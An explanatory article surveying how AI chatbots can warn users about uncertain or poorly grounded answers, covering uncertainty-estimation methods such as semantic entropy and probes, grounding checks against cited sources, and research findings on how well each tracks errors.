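# Warnings About Uncertain or Poorly Grounded AI Answers, and How Well They Track Errors

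## What these warnings are and what they are for

Chatbots and other systems built on large language models, which learn to generate text from huge collections of writing, give wrong answers in the same confident prose as right ones. Developers can make these systems attach warnings to answers that may be wrong. A warning can be a phrase ("I'm not sure, but..."), a highlighted sentence, or a note that a cited page does not support a claim. People ask these systems medical, legal and programming questions, often without the time or knowledge to check the replies, and a good warning shows them what is most worth checking. Whether a warning helps depends on how well the system can estimate whether an answer is wrong, and on how people respond to the warning.

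### Three ways an answer can be weak

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses the question "What's the population of Paraguay?" as an example (OpenAI, 2025). The acceptable answer comes from a web search and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025, with its source. The unacceptable answer presents the 2022 census count of 6,109,644 as the current population. The figures differ by more than 860,000, and a reader who sees only one of them has little reason to doubt it.

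Suppose first that the system answers from memory and gives 6.1 million, 6.9 million and 7.4 million on three runs. The model is uncertain in the sense that its answers disagree. A fitting warning would qualify the number, as in "I think it is six or seven million, but I'm not certain." Someone who needs an exact figure can then look it up.

Now suppose the system does search, states 6.9 million every time, and links to a page that contains only the census count. The problem is grounding, the degree to which the sources support the claim, though the claim may still be true. The user needs a warning that points out the mismatch ("the linked page gives a 2022 count, not a current estimate"), because the remedy is to open the page or find a better one.

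The search tool may instead be off, with training data that stop soon after the census. Every run gives 6,109,644, and a genuine source supports it as a 2022 figure. The outputs show no sign of a problem, but coverage is weak because the material behind the answer does not reach the period the question is about. Coverage can also be thin for a subject or a language, as it might be for a question in Guaraní about a small Paraguayan village. The warning should state the limit, such as the date the model's information ends, so that the user knows what kind of source to turn to.

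These weaknesses often occur together, but a check for one can miss another. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, scored 200 answers from a small OpenAI model, 41 of which an AI judge had marked as wrong. One score measured how much web evidence a search found for the claims in the answer. Another measured how often five repeated answers to the same question contradicted each other. The evidence score reached 0.47 at telling wrong answers from right ones and the contradiction score reached 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The evidence score did poorly partly because the web holds plenty of support for popular misconceptions. The contradiction score cannot catch a mistake that the model repeats every time.

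Some expressions of doubt describe the subject rather than warn that the answer may be wrong. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, which more information can reduce, from uncertainty caused by randomness in the thing itself. A model that puts the chance of heads on a fair coin at 50% is right, and nobody needs to double-check it. An example in OpenAI's Model Spec asks why a made-up company, Acme, wants to buy another. The approved answer gives the reported reasons and, as part of answering correctly, adds that neither company has confirmed them.

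### Standing notices, conditional warnings and their neighbours

A standing notice is a fixed message that appears whatever the answer. In May 2023 every page of ChatGPT carried the notice "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted it after a lawyer had filed invented cases in court, and called it clearly inadequate. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the brief contained six non-existent citations. The same notice had appeared next to every good answer, so it gave no reason to look harder at those six citations, even if the lawyer should have read it, as many people argued at the time. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* has the same limitation. It correctly warns that the model may express high confidence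 in incorrect answers, but this doesn't help a reader judge any particular reply.

A conditional warning appears only when the system estimates that an answer, or part of it, is at higher risk of being wrong. OpenAI also illustrates this with MD5 hashes, which are 32-character strings that a fixed calculation produces from any piece of text. Requests for the hashes of "hello" and "gremlin" are worded alike and look equally hard to a reader, but only the "hello" hash appears in many programming tutorials, so a model can recall it. OpenAI wants the model to give that hash outright, and counts adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. For "gremlin", it wants the model to admit that it is not sure and recommend a proper tool.

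Refusal goes further and withholds the answer. Yang and colleagues treat it as one form of "selection", in which a system identifies inputs it is likely to get wrong and then abstains or asks for more information. For example, if a user requests the roster of "the giants", a model might ask which team they mean. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, a system that could identify its wrong answers with certainty would not need warnings, because it could withhold those answers and give the rest without hedging. Warnings are useful when the system can only estimate whether an answer is right.

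Advice to see a doctor reflects how much is at stake, and the answer that comes with it may be sound, so it is not a warning of this kind, though it is easily mistaken for one. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025. They had GPT-4o rate the 908 replies on a five-step scale, from no disclaimer to an urgent referral. The advice was appropriately stronger for more urgent cases, but 97% of the replies, all but 27, pointed the patient to a professional. Of the questions, 77 described complaints that could wait or that suited self-care. These drew 308 replies, so at least nine in ten replies to mild cases must also have contained the advice. Because the advice was so common, patients could not have used it to pick out the bad answers.

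Researchers disagree on whether advice to see a doctor counts as a disclaimer. Reis and colleagues rate disclaimers and referrals on the same scale, where a plain "see your GP" scores four out of five. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counts only explicit statements that the model is not a licensed professional and that its reply cannot replace professional advice, on the ground that "consult your physician" does not disclose the model's limits. The stricter definition is better for finding errors, but it is still not strict enough, because "I am not a doctor" is equally true whether the answer is right or wrong. It becomes a conditional warning only if the risk of error in that reply triggers it.

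### Right or wrong, flagged or not

When a system warns about only some of its answers, each answer falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is flagged and whether it is correct. A flagged answer carries a conditional warning.

| | The answer is wrong | The answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Error caught | False alarm |
| **Not flagged** | Missed error | Rightly left alone |

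A false alarm is a warning on a right answer, and a missed error is a wrong answer without a warning. Four rates follow from the table. Warning frequency is the share of all answers that the system flags. Warning precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and it matters most to someone deciding whether to check a flagged answer. Detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the system flags. The unflagged error rate is the share of answers without a warning that are wrong. Users seldom think about this last rate, although it describes the risk they take when they rely on an unflagged answer.

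A system can do very well on one of these rates and still be useless. If it flags every answer, as a standing notice does, its detection rate is perfect, but its precision is no better than its overall error rate. If it flags almost nothing, its few warnings may all be correct while most of its errors go unmarked. Warnings are informative only when flagged answers are wrong more often than unflagged ones, that is, when warning precision is higher than the unflagged error rate.

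The table assumes that an answer is either right or wrong, and that somebody knows which. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, that most studies make both assumptions and that these assumptions fit generative systems poorly. A long reply may contain twenty claims, one of which is false. Counting by claim instead of by answer helps. It also reveals misplaced warnings, which counting by answer would hide. A warning attached to the wrong sentence is a false alarm, and it leaves the actual error unflagged.

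### Why readers miss errors on their own

Good prose used to be some evidence of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues explain this with signalling theory, which holds that a signal is trustworthy as long as it is hard to fake. Articulate writing took education and editing, so it was loosely associated with competence. Language models now let anyone produce it with little effort, but readers have not adjusted. According to Passi and colleagues, they often treat the fluency, length and speed of an output as signs of its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues add that models state fabrications as confidently as facts, and expect errors to become harder to spot as systems improve, because the remaining ones will be more convincing.

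Experiments support this, within limits. Zhang and colleagues had 81 people rate true and fabricated summaries. With no signal to guide them, participants gave the fabrications a mean of 6.28 and the true texts 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 working professionals whether each of 15 AI explanations of a reasoning problem was correct. Participants judged correct explanations accurately about 71% to 81% of the time, depending on length, but faulty ones only 25% to 54% of the time, on a yes-or-no question where guessing would score 50%. The researchers had planted each error in the final conclusion and left the earlier reasoning intact, so a reader who followed the steps could have noticed the mismatch. The figures for each length are rough because there were only seven faulty explanations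 across three lengths, but the drop is large. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a similar pattern among people evaluating chatbot answers, who recognised fewer errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

### Reliance, and what counts as a useful warning

A warning should change a user's reliance on AI answers. Reliance is appropriate when the user accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is behavior, from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, a hurried programmer may distrust a suggested piece of code but paste it in anyway, which is overreliance if the code has a security hole.

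Judging people by outcomes alone can count sensible decisions as mistakes. Passi and colleagues discuss a case in which a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the AI has acted sensibly even when it is wrong, but the outcome-based definition counts this as overreliance. Similarly, someone who accepts an unmarked answer from a system whose unmarked answers are very rarely wrong has made a reasonable bet. If the answer is wrong, the fault lies in the system's failure to flag it. The categories of accepting and rejecting are also crude, since people may keep half of a chatbot's answer, open a source or ask again.

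A useful warning distinguishes wrong answers from right ones and changes what the user does. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* describes warnings that failed to do the first. For each of ten invented eye cases, its researchers compared the share of potentially harmful answers with the share that carried a disclaimer about the AI's limits. They found almost no linear relation between the two for DeepSeek R1, so a patient would have learned almost nothing from the disclaimer about whether an answer was potentially harmful.

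OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. People can respond strongly to an accurate signal. When Zhang and colleagues gave participants an indicator of how much verified evidence supported each text, the ratings of true and fabricated summaries moved 4.15 points apart. But the researchers had set the indicator by hand so that it was always correct. The formula meant to produce it automatically scored 0.54 on their 200 test answers, where guessing scores 0.5.

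## Estimating how uncertain an answer is

A conditional warning needs a trigger, usually a score that rises as an answer becomes more likely to be wrong. Developers can get this score from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the confidence it states when asked, the agreement among repeated answers, or the numbers inside the network as it writes. None of these methods involves consulting sources, so the score doesn't measure whether sources support the answer.

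Researchers usually evaluate uncertainty scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking. A model that assigned 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would score a perfect 1 despite being poorly calibrated.

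| Signal | Input | Output | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token the model wrote | A number per token or per answer | Almost none | Doubt about wording looks like doubt about facts |
| Stated confidence | The question and the answer | A percentage | A few words, or one short call | Quality varies with the model and the prompt |
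| Agreement among samples | Several answers to one question | The share that agree, or an entropy | A full answer per sample | Repeated errors look certain |
| Probe | Internal activations, plus marked answers for training | An error score | Little, once trained | Accuracy drops on unfamiliar subjects |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, tested many ways of turning these probabilities into a measure of uncertainty. The simplest is one minus the probability of the top token. Another is the entropy of the whole distribution, which is high when many tokens were serious candidates. For a complete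 answer a common choice is perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token, given everything before it. A three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a perplexity of 1.41. If every token had a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1.

The model computes these numbers while writing an answer, so using them takes almost no extra computation. Because it computes them at every step, they could also help a developer find the doubtful part of a sentence. But developers can use them only if the provider exposes them, and OpenAI does not do so for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6.

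The main problem is that the probabilities apply to specific wordings. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" compete for probability although they give the same answer, so a model can look unsure when only the phrasing is uncertain. Long answers can also hide an unlikely token. If every token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.95, the perplexity is 1.05. Lowering the probability of one token, perhaps a digit in a date, to 0.2 raises the perplexity only to 1.07, though the date may well be wrong. *IUQ* (2026) reports that methods based on token probabilities become less effective as answers get longer.

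### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of 16 uncertainty methods, each model received the question and its own answer again and was asked for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the answer was correct. A related method, P(True), asks the model whether the answer is true and measures the probability it assigns to the token "True".

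Either method takes one short extra call. Asking for the answer and the confidence in the same reply avoids that call, but *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that the request can change the model's reasoning and lead to lower accuracy or overconfidence in mathematics.

How well stated confidence works depends heavily on the model. On factual questions with one right answer, its AUROC was 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and 0.92 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The 0.92 was the highest score for any of the 16 methods on any of the five models in the main experiment. It is less reliable than it looks because GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 questions wrong.

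How a model is asked for its confidence also matters. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of getting a confidence figure from models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In mathematics, the AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.74. The weakest method in every subject group was to have the model reread its reasoning and judge confidence from the hedging language in it, so phrases like "I'm not sure" are apparently a poor guide to whether the final answer is wrong.

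### Agreement among repeated answers, and semantic entropy

When a model has no firm basis for an answer, asking again often produces a different one. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model repeatedly asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues call answers that are both wrong and arbitrary in this way "confabulations".

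To measure agreement, software has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers before it measures their spread. Three members of the team had published an earlier version in 2023, and the 2024 paper in *Nature* made the method widely known. It works as follows:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
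2. Compare the answers. Two belong in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or by a smaller model built for that task.
3. Give each group a probability p. In the simplest version this is the group's share of the samples. The fuller version also uses the token probabilities of the answers.
4. Compute H = −Σ p ln p, adding over the groups.

If ten answers about sotorasib fall into groups of six, three and one, the groups have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to H, which is therefore about 0.90. If all ten answers agree, there is one group with probability 1, and H is 0 because ln 1 is 0. If all ten differ, H reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30.

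Every answer to the same question gets the same entropy score. In the split case, H is 0.90 whether the user sees the answer that six samples gave or the one that a single sample gave, even though the first is probably much more likely to be correct. A simpler measure is the share of samples that agree with the displayed answer, which would be 0.6 for the first and 0.1 for the second. A developer who wants to flag individual answers may therefore need that share as well as the entropy.

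The grouping step can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups, so the method predicted a confabulation, and a warning based on that score would have been a false alarm.

The bigger practical objection is the extra computation, since ten samples mean ten more answers to generate. To do most of this computation in advance, Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *UALIGN*, sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the entropy from the share of answers in each group, and trained a model to predict that entropy from the question alone. The prediction takes little computation at run time, but it only estimates the entropy that sampling would have given.

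The original benchmark scores are now mostly of historical interest. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from the Llama 2, Falcon and early Mistral families, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a classifier trained on internal states. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) also ranked agreement among samples above stated confidence and perplexity on every dataset and both models it covered. Newer comparisons are less favourable to this approach.

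### Probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes one such list, often the one for the last token of the answer, and outputs a score for how likely the answer is to be wrong. To train it, a developer collects the model's answers, marks each one right or wrong, and fits the classifier to predict those marks from the activations. Running the probe adds very little computation, but it requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders cannot build one for a closed system.

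Moore and colleagues instead trained probes, which are simple linear models, to predict from activations how uncertain people were about a question, measured by how much their answers varied or how long they took. The probes tracked this uncertainty more closely than the output probabilities did. The researchers call the match between model and human uncertainty "uncertainty alignment", but a model may correctly answer a question that divides people. Their result suggests that activations contain information missing from the output, but it doesn't show that using this information would catch more errors.

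Probes learn from examples, which may not resemble what users ask later. The classifier that Farquhar and colleagues tested performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions. This matters for warnings because developers most need the score to be reliable on questions unlike the training data.

### Ambiguous questions and questions with several right answers

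A high uncertainty score may mean that the model lacks a fact, which the user could look up. It may also mean that the question permits more than one answer. In that case, the system should perhaps ask what the user meant, or there may be no problem.

*Why Don't You Know?* was designed to separate these cases. Its researchers had GPT-5 help write three versions of each of 539 questions, which people then checked and edited. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The last omits so much context that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification, and any direct answer to it counted as wrong. These are AUROC figures for three of the 16 methods on two of the larger models:

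| Model and method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, with ambiguous questions mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, token probability | 0.722 | 0.629 | 0.729 |
| GPT-4.1, semantic entropy | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.715 |
| GPT-4.1, stated confidence | 0.921 | 0.625 | 0.662 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, token probability | 0.812 | 0.632 | 0.732 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, semantic entropy | 0.847 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
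| Llama-3.3-70B, stated confidence | 0.819 | 0.519 | 0.740 |

Uncertainty scores rise when a question has several right answers. If N answers are equally good, a model that has learned all of them may give each a probability of 1/N, so each has an uncertainty of ln N. For the two Civil War factions that is 0.69, the same score a model would get if it split its probability evenly between one right answer and one wrong one. Repeated samples differ for the same reason. Warnings based on these scores would produce false alarms on good answers.

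Ambiguity has the opposite effect. The models mostly chose one reading and answered as if it were the only one. GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification, and the model that asked most often did so for only 3.5% of the ambiguous questions. Once a model settles on a reading, its samples agree and its token probabilities are high, so neither reveals the ambiguity. For GPT-4.1, the mixed set almost entirely tests whether a measure can detect this problem, because 539 of its 567 wrong answers there were replies to ambiguous questions. Its stated confidence tracked errors very well on clear questions but poorly on the mixed set.

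None of the 16 methods can distinguish missing knowledge from an ambiguous question, since each produces a single number. In some newer models, though, stated confidence does seem to respond to ambiguity. A smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well a score picks out the answers to discard, from 0 for random to 1 for perfect. Adding ambiguous questions lowered the ratio for stated confidence by 0.05 on GPT-5.4 and 0.09 on GPT-5.6, and lowered it by between 0.20 and 0.42 for three of the four agreement measures.

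A method from *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) separates the two causes by generating several clarified versions of the question, having the model answer each, and comparing the answers. Suppose someone asks who coaches "the Giants", and the system draws ten answers for the New York football team and ten for the San Francisco baseball team. If all ten football answers give one name and all ten baseball answers give another, the entropy of the pooled answers is 0.69, but the entropy within each reading is 0. The question is ambiguous, and the system should ask which team the user means. If each set of ten is instead split evenly between the same two names, the pooled entropy is still 0.69, but so is the entropy within each reading. Clarifying the question would not help, because the model lacks the fact. The method requires more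 sampled answers for each additional reading, and the readings it generates may not include the one the user had in mind.

### Errors that the model repeats

The main errors that semantic entropy misses are those the model repeats on every run, such as the out-of-date population figure for Paraguay. That answer has a semantic entropy of 0, the same as an answer that is reliably right. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their method does not help with such systematic errors.

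Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how serious the problem is. They drew 15 extra samples for each wrong answer and labelled the error "self-consistent" if all 15 meant the same as the original. They then tested methods from all four families on four open models and two question sets. The ranges below cover the eight resulting AUROC figures for each method:

| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Errors that never vary |
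|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on another question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, tested on its own question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy falls from the best of the methods that need no training to worse than guessing in most cases when the errors are self-consistent. This follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. The samples all agree for every self-consistent error but not for every right answer, so on average the errors look more certain. The drop for the other methods is more informative because the definition didn't require it. Even the probes did worse, which suggests that these errors also resemble right answers to some extent inside the network.

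Larger models do not seem to solve this. In tests by Tan and colleagues, models with 70 billion or more parameters made far fewer errors that vary between samples than models with 1 to 3 billion did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The study did not cover today's leading models, but if the pattern holds for them, sampling will be unable to detect a growing share of the remaining errors.

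Tan and colleagues propose using a second model, because different models seldom make the same mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They fed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined its score with the original probe's. For probes tested on their own question set, this raised AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

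Much of the benefit may come from having a bigger model check a smaller one. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, adding a 3-billion-parameter checker raised the AUROC from 0.825 to only 0.836 or 0.845, depending on the checker, while adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. When the checker was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave the original model's probe no weight. A company that already runs the strongest model available would have to rely on a comparable model that makes different mistakes, or on an outside source.

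*Probability is Not Enough* describes other recent methods that use signals from a second model. One corrects the assistant's confidence using its base model, the version from before it was trained as an assistant. Others run additional or slightly altered models over the same chain of reasoning and measure the uncertainty of each model's predictions at every token. These methods have the same potential advantage, but models trained on similar data may also share misconceptions.

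### Long answers

A biography may contain 25 claims, and a single score for the whole text doesn't show which are false. Most methods for long answers therefore split the text into claims and score each one separately.

Semantic entropy is awkward to adapt here. *SeSE* (2025) describes the steps: break the text into claims, write questions that each claim could answer, and ask the model those questions again. A simpler alternative is to generate the whole biography several times and check how many of the new versions support each claim. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. It also tests a method that builds a network linking claims to the sampled texts that support them, then scores each claim by how central it is. The compute figures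 below are calculated from the paper's formulas and settings for an answer with 25 claims, and the AUROC ranges cover the best variant of each method on each model.

| Method | Extra generations | Text comparisons | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each claim against ten new answers | 11 | 250 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Network of claims and answers | 31 | about 750 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
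| Turn each claim into a question | 176 | 125 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The method that needs the most computation also performs worst on generated text. Bouchard and colleagues explain why using the example claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The natural question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give different answers that are all true. This is another case of the problem of several right answers, and splitting text into very small claims makes it worse. Farquhar and colleagues had reported better results with larger pieces of text.

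Asking the model for its confidence in each claim ranked between the question-based method and the other two, and cost much less to run than any of them. The usefulness of token probabilities varied by model. On the biographies, an answer's average token probability had a correlation of 0.56 with its factual accuracy for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.03 for both Gemini models. A developer therefore can't assume that a score that works on one company's model will work on another's.

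Checking claims against new answers seems the sensible default. The gains beyond five samples were negligible, so six extra generations would be enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash illustrates how useful scores of this quality would be for warnings. Its biography claims were 72% correct. After the researchers discarded the least certain half, about 90% of the remaining claims were correct, so roughly 54% of the discarded ones were too. If the system had flagged those claims instead of removing them, its warning precision would have been about 46% and its unflagged error rate about 10%. That is a real difference, but the system would have had to flag half the claims to achieve it.

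### Reasoning models

Sampling takes more computation when models reason at length before answering, because each new sample repeats the entire chain of reasoning. Del and colleagues tested three mid-sized open models on 17 sets of questions, mostly multiple choice, allowing up to 60,000 tokens per sample. They compared the models' stated confidence, the share of samples that agreed, and the average of the two.

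| AUROC | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, two samples | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both combined, two samples | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both combined, eight samples | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

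Using both signals with two samples works better than using either signal alone with eight. The signals complement each other because they often mark different answers as doubtful, especially when there are few samples. Del and colleagues recommend this combination, and the advice looks sound, although the headline gain in mathematics is somewhat inflated. The gain was 0.23 on a set of just 60 competition problems, but 0.07 and 0.09 on the two large mathematics sets.

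Agreement among samples was a weaker signal here than it had been for older models. In a direct test on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, agreement was much less informative when the model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly, even with the same total number of tokens. This may be because a long chain of reasoning already covers and rules out alternatives that would otherwise have appeared as different answers.

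It is still unclear which signal is better. In a small test in *Why Don't You Know?*, the best agreement measure did better than stated confidence on clear factual questions, with prediction rejection ratios of 0.75 against 0.63 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 against 0.48 for GPT-5.6. When the test also included ambiguous questions and questions with several right answers, as real users' questions do, stated confidence did better, with ratios of 0.54 against 0.39 for GPT-5.4 and 0.42 against 0.28 for GPT-5.6. Neither this test nor the one by Del and colleagues included probes.

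The subject of a question can affect how well uncertainty estimates identify errors more than the estimation method does. In tests by Del and colleagues, stated confidence from one sample had an AUROC of only 0.57 in law, compared with 0.79 in engineering. Combining both signals over eight samples raised the AUROC in law to 0.68. Warnings that use the same threshold for both subjects would therefore be much less informative for legal questions, even if they worked well on average.

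## Detecting weak grounding and thin coverage

A grounding check compares an answer with its cited sources to test whether they support it, usually using a second language model. Uncertainty scores do not measure this support.

A checker needs the source as well as the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that they did not allow an estimate, although one passage put the cost at 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. A checker that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, since the answer was fluent and suitably cautious. The same checker caught the error when it was also given the passages. On a larger set of labelled claims, three checkers had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with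 it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad claims a checker flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The weakest checker with the source beat the strongest one without it, although their prices differed more than tenfold.

### How a grounding check works

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own, with names in place of "it" or "they".
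2. For each claim, find the relevant passage in the pages that the answer cites or the system retrieved.
3. Test whether the passage supports the claim.
4. Combine the results, for example as the share of claims that pass.
5. Flag the claims that fail.

Suppose a system replies, "Paraguay's 2022 census counted 6,109,644 people, and the population had reached about 6.97 million by January 2025. Asunción is the capital and the largest city." It cites a census report for the first sentence and an encyclopedia entry for the second.

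| Claim | What the cited page contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 census counted 6,109,644 people | The same count | Supported |
| The population was about 6.97 million in January 2025 | Only the 2022 count | Unsupported |
| Asunción is the capital | A statement that it is the capital | Supported |
| Asunción is the largest city | A list of cities by size, with Asunción first | Supported |

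Three of the four claims pass, so the support rate is 75%. The system should highlight the January 2025 figure and note that the cited report stops at 2022.

If the text is split too coarsely, a claim can be accepted on partial evidence. When "the capital and the largest city" stays in one piece, a page that only calls Asunción the capital may be enough for it to pass. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this among its recurring errors. Splitting too finely can remove context. "The drug reduced deaths among patients over 60" can turn into "The drug reduced deaths", which the trial may not support. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) addresses this by testing the retrieved passages against the full claim again.

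A fact that the splitter leaves out never reaches the checker. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) examined the claims their splitter extracted from 100 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the splitter missed 273 facts, about one in six.

Each claim also needs its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that splitting a claim into parts improved results significantly only when they matched each part to its own passage. Reusing the whole claim's evidence for every part didn't help and often made results worse. The matched passage can be short. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, a checker given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full source.

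The wording of a warning should reflect why a claim failed. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) first test whether any material the system had supports a sentence. If none does, they call the sentence a hallucination. Otherwise, they check whether the supporting material had a citation and whether the sentence carries all the citations it needs. They applied this to AI-Q, an Nvidia research system in which several AI agents search, take notes and write. The agent that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors in it. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. For most of its errors, "the linked page does not support this" would therefore be an accurate warning, unlike "the system made this up."

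### Why support differs from truth

The flagged figure in the Paraguay example is a real estimate for January 2025. The check correctly flagged it because the census report doesn't contain it, but a user who took the flag as a sign of error would reject a valid estimate.

A false claim can also pass a check against its source. For *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) collected ten apparent tsunami warnings from the official feed of the US National Weather Service and later discovered that all ten were test messages. The weather assistant under study did not filter out tests. If it had told users that a tsunami warning was in force, the reply would have been false even though it matched its source.

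A correct claim can also appear unsupported because the cited page changed before researchers checked it. Xu and colleagues found support for only 48% of claims in Google's summaries on climate topics, mostly because people had asked about the weather. The summaries gave live temperatures and rain chances, and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them, often hours or days later. Many of the "unsupported" values may have been correct when Google displayed them.

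*Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test by Oumi, a company that sells grounding checkers and other tools for building AI models. The test covered 1,609 Google summaries, each answering a factual question with a known answer. About 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. If Google had flagged every summary containing an unsupported claim, it would have flagged 842 correct ones. Only 137 summaries were wrong, so even if the flags had caught all of them, only 14% of flagged summaries would have been wrong, compared with 8.5% of all summaries. This may undervalue the flags, because Oumi counted a summary as correct if it answered the question, and some of the unsupported extra claims may have been false. Still, a grounding flag works better as advice to find another source than as a judgment about whether the claim is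 true.

### How often citations fail to support the text

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 summaries and 98,020 checkable claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned the fact in 7.0% of claims. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. For example, one summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to the source it would only loop around it. The sources conflicted on the remaining 1.4%. The software could not read cited posts and videos on social platforms. If those had supported every unsupported claim in the summaries that linked to them, the share of unsupported claims would have been about 5.3%.

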